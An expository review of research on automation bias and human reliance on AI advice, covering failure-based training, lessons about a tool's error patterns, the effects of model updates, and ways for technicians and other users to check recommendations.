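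But a failure at the start could backfire. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work by the same researchers in which both good and bad first impressions affected how people relied on a system. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that after an AI misled users, they trusted it less and did worse on the next task, although feedback generally raised both trust and performance over time.

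He and colleagues varied the order of their eight practice reviews. Of the 60 people who saw the AI's successes first, 14 later scored above 80% without simply copying the AI, compared with 9 of the 58 who saw its failures first and 11 of the 57 who had no training. The differences in reliance between groups were not statistically significant, so this is a weak reason to prefer one order. The Berlin sequence is a reasonable default. Trainees first learn to do the job by hand, then learn to use the aid, and see it fail while an instructor is there to discuss the failures.

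Staged failures should also happen under conditions close to those of real work. Bahner's students had to watch for faults while keeping up with the simulator's routine side tasks. A trainee whose only task is to find the planted error gets no practice at noticing errors while busy. Van Paassen (2024) argues that simulator training with automation and equipment failures will still be necessary when AI enters the workplace.

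Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, proposes training drivers of partly automated cars on simulated drives that include missed hazards and false alarms, but also cases where the car correctly reacts to a danger the driver can't see. Drivers would learn when to leave the system alone as well as when to take over. A maintenance course could also include a surprising diagnosis that turns out to be right.

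### How long the effect lasts

Bahner and colleagues tested their students within hours of training, so their results do not show how the students would have performed over the following month. In the 2016 experiment, a three-hour test took place a week after training. People who had trained with different kinds of failure still began the test with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared as it went on. This does not prove that the training had worn off, because people's behaviour does not always match their trust.

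Research on misinformation gives a rough idea of how quickly such lessons might fade. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares failure-based AI courses to "inoculation", in which people see weakened examples of misleading arguments so that they can resist stronger ones. It cites a finding that this protection weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. Recognising a false news story is a different skill from checking a pump diagnosis, so 13 days is no basis for a training schedule. The only evidence for the courses themselves comes from informal classroom observations, with no comparison group. Students at first accepted the AI's output and grew more critical after it made mistakes.

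Miller proposes a test that would provide better evidence. Drivers would return to the simulator after about a month and face both failures they had practised and new ones. The new ones matter because operators who recognise only the exact fault from the course have learned very little. Miller gives no results, and the Berlin experiments did not test this kind of transfer either.

Experienced operators may also respond differently from students. Engineering students who have used an aid for an hour have few habits to unlearn, whereas an operator may have seen the same program give good advice for years. One staged failure might therefore affect the operator less, or it might affect them more because it is so unexpected.

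Repeating the exercise is the obvious precaution. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose regular exercises to test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. These could double as refreshers if users learn the results. The right interval between exercises is unknown. A plant could begin to find it by repeating the exercise after one month for some operators and after three for others, then comparing how many in each group miss a new staged fault.

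## Teaching users where a particular tool fails

A technician who has watched a tool fail in training knows that it can go wrong, but may not know when to expect errors. Many tools are often wrong on kinds of case that can be described, such as the newly restarted pumps in the earlier example. Trainers can build lessons about these failure patterns from the tool's error record, a set of past cases for which someone has established the right answer.

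### Learning from chosen examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses a simple model of how people learn about an AI. A user starts with a habit, such as handing a question to the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each example with feedback corrects the habit for cases that seem similar to that example, and the user keeps following the habit in all other cases. An algorithm can use this model to choose examples one at a time, each time picking the one that would most reduce the user's remaining errors.

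Four examples raised accuracy on an image-sorting task from 91% to 96% for a simulated learner who followed the model exactly. Real people were harder to teach. In the main experiment, they answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could let an AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. Fifty participants worked through nine chosen examples. After each one, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, compared two related passages that called for opposite choices, and wrote down a rule. They could reread their rules during the test.

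The taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 on the test, compared with 57.6 for 50 untaught participants. The taught group was at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Half of the taught participants wrote accurate rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people", and some wrote irrelevant ones. The gap doesn't prove that knowing the right rule helped, since people who can work out a rule from an example may also be better at answering the questions. But if half of the users don't work out the rule from a well-chosen example, the trainer should probably state the rule.

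### From an error record to a lesson

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the process, including the wording of the lessons. Their method, IntegrAI, has five steps:

1. People do the task alone and then with the AI, without training. The researchers record their answers and whether they used the AI's.
2. Software arranges the cases so that similar ones are close together, then searches for regions where people should change what they do. In each region, a single instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it, must suit most of the cases and lead to fewer errors than people's existing habits.
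3. A language model reads 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside it, and describes what sets the region apart.
4. The software looks for counterexamples, such as a case outside the region that fits the description well or one inside that fits it badly. The language model rewrites the description to take account of them, and the cycle repeats.
5. Users learn about one region at a time. They try a case with the AI's answer in view and find out who was right. They then see the region's description, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI are there, and more cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

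One region, for example, consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description covered the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of traffic. A photograph of a busy city street at night revealed this omission, and the final description specified an "uncongested highway".

The second step is to find the kinds of case where people should change their behaviour, which are not always those where the AI is weak. If the AI does badly on some kind of case but people working alone do worse, the lesson is to use the AI. The method can therefore correct under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

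### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as marketing, anatomy and statistics, and were shown GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation. Everyone who worked with the AI first saw a summary of its accuracy. Some also saw prompts during the test to use or ignore the AI on a particular case.

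| Group | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and prompts, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and prompts, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points (the paper's introduction gives 5.2%), and people decided in about six seconds instead of eight. On the multiple-choice questions, the lessons had no effect. Prompts without lessons seemed to lower accuracy on those questions by about five points and add six seconds to each. The drop in accuracy could be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

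It is also unclear whether the descriptions caused the gain on traffic lights. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions of regions, scored 80.4%. The group given the full lessons scored only 2.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The descriptions also gave users little useful information. One described "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage".

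Seven of the ten descriptions mentioned traffic lights, which users were trying to find. People can use a lesson only if they can recognise the pattern before they know the answer. For example, a technician who learns only that an aid often misses cracked impellers still can't tell which of the pumps it has passed to open up. Knowing that it often misses them just after a restart would help the technician choose.

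### Which patterns are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible reasons why the lessons had failed on the multiple-choice questions: the AI's errors had no pattern, the software missed the patterns, or the lessons helped in a way that final accuracy did not capture.

To look for patterns worth teaching, they defined two measures:

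coverage = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ all the tool's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Suppose a pump aid has made 5,000 diagnoses, of which 50 were wrong. An engineer tries three candidate patterns.

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump restarted within the past day | 20 | 180 | 40% | 0.11 |
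| Loose vibration sensor | 6 | 4 | 12% | 1.5 |
| Pump in the main hall | 30 | 2,970 | 60% | 0.01 |

The main hall has the highest coverage but is useless as a lesson, because the aid is wrong on 1% of the pumps there, the same as everywhere else. The hall has most of the errors only because it has most of the pumps. The loose sensor has the highest error ratio, with six diagnoses in ten wrong, but a user who learned only about loose sensors would still be unprepared for 88% of the errors. The restart pattern is the most useful of the three because it contains two-fifths of the errors in only 4% of the cases.

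Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the tool is wrong at least a third of the time. That cutoff suits the lesson they had in mind, which is not to use the tool for a certain type of question, but it would exclude the restart pattern. They also note that the right cutoff depends on the stakes, and a lesson about when to check can be worthwhile at a much lower ratio. With the costs in the earlier pump example, a technician should check any recommendation with more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. The aid is wrong on 10% of restarted pumps but on only about 0.5% of the pumps outside the first two patterns, so the technician should check the restarted pumps and accept the advice on the rest.

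They found patterns in GPT-3.5's errors. In the health questions from the multiple-choice test, two subjects passed the cutoff and contained 36.7% of the errors. In a separate set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, five of the skills tested passed it and accounted for 37.6% of the errors. A lack of patterns to teach therefore did not explain why the lessons had failed.

### Finding and describing the patterns

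The software had more trouble describing the error patterns. Stringham and colleagues gave four automatic methods the same error records and compared the resulting descriptions with the known patterns. A language model scored each match from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed closely with a person's. Descriptions that scored 4 were generally good enough to teach from, while those that scored 3 often left out something important.

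IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 across seven test sets. The simplest method, showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5. A poor description can be worse than none. One known pattern involved multiplying and dividing fractions, but a method described it as fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", so someone who learned that description would check the wrong problems.

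Newer methods search more actively for failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a method that generates new test questions with verifiable answers, looks for more failures near those it has already found, and groups them into kinds that can be described. The method in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) can detect only weaknesses that match a concept in its existing set. Either could help a trainer list possible failures, but someone who knows the work should still test each description on cases the software did not use to write it.

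Chance can also produce convincing patterns. Suppose a tool has made 20 errors in 2,000 recommendations, scattered at random. A group of 100 cases will contain one error on average and has less than a 2% chance of containing four or more. But an analyst who checks 50 unrelated groups of this size, defined by site, shift, supplier and so on, has a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one with four or more. If the pattern is real, it should appear again in the next few months' records.

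### Predicting a failure and correcting it

The third possibility was that the lessons had taught people something that final accuracy did not show. Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, 20 of the multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use the AI for each one. They could answer yes, no or uncertain. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and answered again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, a large effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average, and those with it gained 11.

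The improvement was uneven, as these examples show:

| Subject | Right before the lesson | Right after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions outside every taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects that improved. The losses seem to have come from people applying a description too broadly. For example, they had learned that the AI did well on sociology and apparently assumed that moral dilemmas were similar. They predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and on only three afterwards. Trainers could guard against this by including near misses, which are cases that look like the pattern but fall outside it.

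Part of the overall gain may also come from the scoring. For questions outside every taught pattern, the right answer was apparently "uncertain", which people had little reason to choose before they learned the patterns. The researchers added five such questions to each set. Learning to choose "uncertain" there shows that someone remembers the lesson, but not that they can predict what the AI will do. The study also had no group that answered twice without a lesson in between.

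Even if the whole gain is real, better predictions need not lead to better decisions. In the 2023 experiment, the same descriptions did not raise final accuracy. People working alone answered only 52.8% of those questions correctly, so a user who rightly suspected the AI often had no better answer to give. In three experiments reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), telling people how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases could improve the combined results of person and AI, but the benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could correct them. Describing a failure pattern, like giving a general warning, is therefore most useful when users also have a way to check the AI's answer.

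### Rare and scattered errors

A lesson about a pattern can prevent only the errors that fit the pattern, and these may be a smaller share of all errors as tools improve. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns above the cutoff, but the more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned that lesson perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem in 2021. They found only a few small groups of errors in one of the best models then available for their task, so they built an AI with obvious weaknesses for their experiment.

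Some errors may have no pattern. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that, on the hardest questions, the errors of larger models were often less consistent than those of smaller ones, though the larger models were more consistent on simple questions. If a tool gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, users can't predict from the question which attempt will be wrong.

Failures that follow a simple, reliable pattern are also easier to learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game in which players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept an AI's verdict, earning four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or skip the bet and use a perfect but costly tool. Players did better when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all the AI's errors than when they had to learn two.

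One player's record shows how slowly people can find even a simple pattern by themselves. The AI was wrong about every small circle. The player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after several more mistakes that the colour didn't matter. A trainer could have explained the pattern in one sentence. At work, where errors are usually much rarer, an operator could take years to see as many examples.

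If errors are so rare and scattered that the best pattern covers only a few per cent of them, a lesson on patterns is probably not worth the time. It could even do harm if users assume the list is complete and stop checking everything else. The lessons in the 2021 experiment left out two of the 11 topics, which allows a weak test of that risk. On those two topics, taught participants scored 70.9 and untaught participants 72.9, but there were too few questions to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

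### When an update makes a lesson false

A new version of a tool can be more accurate overall and still be wrong where the old one was right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how such an update affects users who have learned the old version's weaknesses. Players in the same assembly-line game judged 150 objects, and halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, an AI that had been wrong about all blue squares might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced a new kind of error.

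Players' scores improved when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced new ones, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they kept trusting the AI where it had once been right. These players got feedback after every object, so they could eventually learn the new pattern. Operators who rarely find out whether a recommendation was right would take much longer to learn it.

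Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version of a pump aid is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases, and the new version is right on 860 of those 900 and on 90 of the 100 that the old one got wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. Even though compatibility is about 96%, 40 of the new version's 50 errors are on cases that the old version got right. Lessons based on the old version's errors would cover at most the other ten.

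Recent language models show the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1, but it got wrong 5.7% of the answers that the older model had got right. This share also varied with the wording of the instructions. In the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, it was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. A company that rewrites its assistant's instructions may therefore need to revise its lessons for users even if the model stays the same.

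It is hard to predict which correct answers an update will turn into errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small models with public weights, using tasks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Low confidence in the old model was not enough to identify the new errors, and the best warning sign differed from task to task. Most of the signs also require access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial service don't usually have.

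Users may not notice when an update changes a tool. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that just telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure, but such a notice would not tell a technician which habits to change.

The surest approach is to test the new version before users get it. A plant can keep a few hundred past cases with known answers, run both versions on them and list every case that changed from right to wrong. The trainer can then look for new patterns in the list and withdraw lessons about weaknesses the update has fixed. The trainer should label each lesson with the version it applies to. If the new errors are serious and the trainer has no lesson on them yet, the plant may do better to keep the old version for a while.

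### Lessons for an engineering tool

None of these experiments used an industrial diagnostic tool, but the same method should work for one. For an aid that diagnoses pump faults, the plant would first record each recommendation, the diagnosis the technician made before seeing it, and the actual fault. The plant needs the technician's diagnosis to find out where the aid is more accurate than the technician.

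The true fault is harder to record because maintenance crews mostly find it when they open a pump, and they seldom open one that the aid has rated healthy. If a worn bearing lasts until the next scheduled replacement, nobody may ever learn that the aid missed the wear. Opening a small random sample of the pumps that the aid has rated healthy would give a less biased record.

Even a good record has gaps. As Stringham and colleagues point out, nobody can discover or teach a failure that is missing from the data. Engineers can fill some of the gaps from what they know about the equipment. They can ask the supplier which pump models and operating conditions the training data covered, and they can feed the aid recorded signals with a simulated sensor fault to see what it recommends. The results might lead to lessons like these:

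| Failure pattern | How the technician can recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The vibration reading is frozen, or jumps while speed, pressure and temperature stay steady | Measure again with a hand-held meter before acting on the diagnosis |
| Unusual operating condition | The pump restarted today, or is running at very low flow | Wait until the pump is running normally, then run the diagnosis again |
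| Equipment absent from the training data | The pump model is not on the supplier's list | Diagnose the pump by hand first, and use the aid as a second opinion |

The technician can see each pattern without knowing whether the diagnosis is right, and each has a corresponding action. The engineer should still calculate each pattern's coverage and error ratio where there is enough data, because a plausible weakness may cause few errors.

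Some evidence suggests that knowing a tool's operating conditions helps users. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), the accuracy of an AI that assessed trajectories fell from 100% to 60% during the experiment. Operators who had information about the conditions affecting the AI were better at judging when to agree with it.

Users who understand what triggers a failure can sometimes avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes simulated battles in which researchers had planted weaknesses in an AI that controlled the user's forces. One AI stopped fighting if there was an enemy in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the user had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked this out could lure the enemy out of that quarter and keep using the AI. Similarly, a technician can wait for a restarted pump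 to settle before running the diagnosis.

If a pattern is precise enough to program, users may not need to remember it. The aid could display a warning whenever a pump has restarted that day, or withhold its diagnosis until the readings settle. The prompts in the 2023 experiment had no reliable benefit, so a plant should test such a warning before depending on it. Training is more clearly needed for patterns the software cannot detect, such as a visibly loose sensor that still sends a believable signal.

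## Ways of checking a recommendation

A user who suspects a recommendation is wrong needs a way to check it. Most of the checks that technicians, pilots and programmers can learn fall into five categories.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the case before seeing the advice | Advice that contradicts what the user would have concluded alone | Errors the user would also make | Doing the task every time |
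| Confirm that the input data are sound and the case is within the tool's scope | Faulty sensors, old or mistyped data, unfamiliar equipment | Bad conclusions from good data | Usually a few minutes |
| Look for evidence the tool did not use | Advice that fits the tool's data but not the other facts | Errors that leave no trace in the extra evidence | Anything from a glance at a gauge to opening a pump |
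| Ask what you would observe if the advice were wrong, then look for it | A wrong diagnosis that fits all the readings so far | Alternatives that nobody thinks of | Some thought and usually one test |
| Ask a second person or an independent system | Slips and gaps in the first user's knowledge | Errors that both make | A colleague's time or another tool |

A check is worth doing only if the advice is wrong often enough, as in the earlier pump rule. Users therefore need to know which check suits each case.

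Suppose an aid in a water-treatment plant recommends replacing a filter. The pressure drop across a clean filter is about 0.2 bar, but the gauge now shows 0.8 bar, above the limit of 0.7. The aid displays a graph of the reading climbing over three weeks. A clogged filter is the usual cause, and replacing it will take two people half a day.

Judging the case first would not help here, because the technician would probably draw the same conclusion from the same gauge. But a clogged filter should also reduce the flow, and the flow meter, which the aid doesn't use, shows no change. The technician then asks what would be different if the gauge were faulty, which suggests a test. They isolate the gauge from the pipe and open a small valve that connects its two sides. The pressure on both sides is now equal, so a sound gauge would read zero. This one reads 0.6 bar, which means the true fall is about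 0.2 bar and the filter is clean.

The test takes five minutes. It works because a clogged filter and a faulty gauge would produce different results, whereas both possible causes in the Enbridge control room would have produced the same alarms. Replacing the filter would not have cleared the alarm.

### Deciding first

Designers can make users judge a case for themselves by hiding the advice until they have entered an answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick or habitual decision so that the person has to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before making a diagnosis, or have to consider an alternative before accepting it.

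*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the same information. The table combines these three kinds of forcing, which did not differ reliably.

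| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on pictures the AI got wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on them. It barely changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the explanation at once. Forcing is worth using if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice, but not if the two are equally harmful.

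Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their results support this for complete answers, which included both the ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete answers from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient, the part the AI had got wrong.

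*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of seeing an AI's advice before or after making a judgement. In the first experiment, 150 adults in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The AI's assessment was right for the first two cases and wrong for the third. One group saw the assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first.

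On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. This gap shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not whether judging first protects people from it, because the first group had not yet seen the advice. After seeing it, when they could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% of the first group were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference could easily be chance.

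At least 17 of the 49 people who had started out right ended with a worse answer. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". Similarly, an operator might decide that a valve is stuck, read that it is fine, and settle for "keep an eye on it". An acceptance rate would not count that as following wrong advice, even though the valve would still be stuck.

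A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine simpler cases, gave the same result. The AI was wrong on three of them. After seeing its assessments, 31.3% of the people who had judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice on psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

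Judging first is therefore weak protection unless the user follows up on a disagreement. It may also make people stick to a wrong answer. In the clinical datasets described earlier, many clinicians who had committed to a wrong diagnosis then rejected correct advice. A sensible training rule is that users should treat a disagreement as a reason to run another check and, if they switch, write down the evidence that changed their mind. None of these experiments tested that rule.

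### Knowing what to look for

More checking is often associated with better decisions, but telling people to check more may not improve their decisions. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard scored the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening individual applicants' pages.

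People who opened more of the detailed pages chose more suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). But conscientious people might both open more pages and choose better, so the correlations don't prove that opening pages improved the choices.

The researchers also warned some participants that similar systems make errors and told them to check all the relevant information. On the first job, this group opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with eight in the group without a warning. They did not choose reliably better applicants on either job:

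| Suitable applicants chosen, out of five | No warning | Warning about errors |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Second job | 4.46 | 4.39 |

Scores were already close to the maximum, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. People who had read the warning did rate their own decisions more highly, which could be a problem if extra checking makes users more confident but not more accurate. A third group was told that they were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it, but they did not check reliably more than people who had read nothing about responsibility. Accountability had reduced errors in the flight simulation described earlier, so how an employer applies it may matter.

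A more specific instruction might have worked better. Users could have found the two overrated applicants by comparing each applicant's qualifications with the essential requirements in the job description. A technician can likewise compare the pump model on the nameplate with the model entered in the aid. This is faster than reading everything on the screen, and it would catch a diagnosis that applies to a different pump.

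### When explanations help

Many aids explain their recommendations so that users can judge them, but the explanation for a wrong recommendation can be as clear as the explanation for a right one. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. That would make users more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, as happened in the used-car experiment.

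*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI support and found contradictory results on automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in what the users knew.

The effort of checking may partly explain why some explanations reduce over-reliance and others don't. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Suppose an aid reports that a compressor tripped because its oil pressure fell at 03:12. The operator can check this by looking up that minute in the log instead of reading the whole night's entries. If the aid reports only that the vibration "resembles bearing wear", the explanation mostly makes the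 diagnosis sound better, because the operator still has to analyse the vibration to check it.

The format of an explanation can also affect how well users judge a recommendation. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This is possibly because each step gives the reader something to compare with the scan, whereas a list may suggest that the model has already ruled out the alternatives.

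Users may also rely on explanations instead of the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or call for more research, and they could open the two documents it was based on from the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

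| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The differences between groups in use of the verdict could be due to chance, so the explanations had no clear effect on reliance. All three groups distinguished fairly well between right and wrong verdicts. Overall, participants relied on right verdicts more often than wrong ones by about 37 percentage points, a far wider gap than in the used-car experiment, although the tasks were very different. Everyone could open the documents, so we can't tell how much the evidence helped.

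The experiment suggests that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. For a maintenance aid, this is a reason to put the raw vibration trace beside the diagnosis instead of in another program. A trainer can also teach people to open the trace before they read the explanation.

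### Confidence signals

A tool can display a confidence level with each recommendation to show users which ones most need checking. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 63% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty did not predict whether the verdict was right, and they did not warn participants. Users need to know whether the tool's confidence levels have matched its accuracy in the past.

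*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi and colleagues (June 2026), reports a randomised trial of a more elaborate signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a coloured light with a number showing three language models' average confidence in the recommendation.

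The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for people who already had training, since planted errors still misled trained physicians in the team's 2025 trial, but the true effect could be quite small. The score covers all six cases, so physicians may have gained by rejecting wrong advice, by accepting right advice, or both. The same group saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case rating, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

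The signal may also have looked better than it would in daily use because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists the three raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also supplied the advice. It might easily detect an error that a researcher had inserted into its answer, but it would be less likely to detect its own mistake, because whatever led it to the wrong diagnosis could also lead it to rate that diagnosis highly.

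The trial did not test what physicians do once the signal is gone. People used to seeing a red light on doubtful advice may assume that advice without a light is safe, which would be an omission error. Trainers could guard against this by turning the signal off for some practice cases and asking trainees to choose a check themselves. They should also explain what each colour means. Under the registered plan, green required all three models to be 100% confident, but they could still be wrong.

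### When the tool gives no advice

A tool can withhold advice that is likely to be wrong instead of displaying a warning. Researchers call this abstention. It ought to help users who can do the task themselves, because Wickens and colleagues found that a missing diagnosis did much less harm than a wrong one.

Withholding advice also affects how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 adults make eight personal finance decisions, giving their own answer before each piece of advice. The researchers told one group that the AI advised only when its input would be useful, and the AI abstained on two of that group's first six decisions. The other group got advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions.

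| Accepted advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The increase among self-rated experts was probably good for them, because all the advice was sound and their final answers were also more often right. They reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Having to compare every recommendation with their own view seems to have gradually made them less willing to listen. The small fall among the other participants could be due to chance.

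This experiment concerns under-reliance. It does not show that abstention prevents people from following wrong advice, because the researchers chose at random which advice to withhold, and none of it was wrong. A real tool would need to abstain mainly on the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Its users would also need to learn to make their own diagnosis when it gives no advice, rather than assume that nothing is wrong.

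### Second opinions and shared errors

A second person may not provide an independent check. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding a partner did not reliably reduce errors, perhaps because both people were working with the same aid. In Agudo and colleagues' study, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong assessment were right much more often than those who had. This suggests that a technician who wants an independent opinion should ask a colleague "What do you make of these readings?" before mentioning the aid's diagnosis.

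They also propose reversing the usual order, so that a person decides first and the AI then looks for possible mistakes. A third person or a committee would settle any disagreement. They didn't test this arrangement. Few night shifts have a third person to spare, but a plant could reserve the arrangement for decisions that are hard to undo.

A second AI system costs less than a colleague, but it may make the same errors as the first. Suppose the first system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the second agrees with 900 of the 950 right ones. If the second also agrees with only five of the wrong ones, about one in 180 of the recommendations they agree on is wrong. If it agrees with 30 of the wrong ones, about one in 31 is wrong. Agreement is much less reassuring in the second case, but it looks the same to the user.

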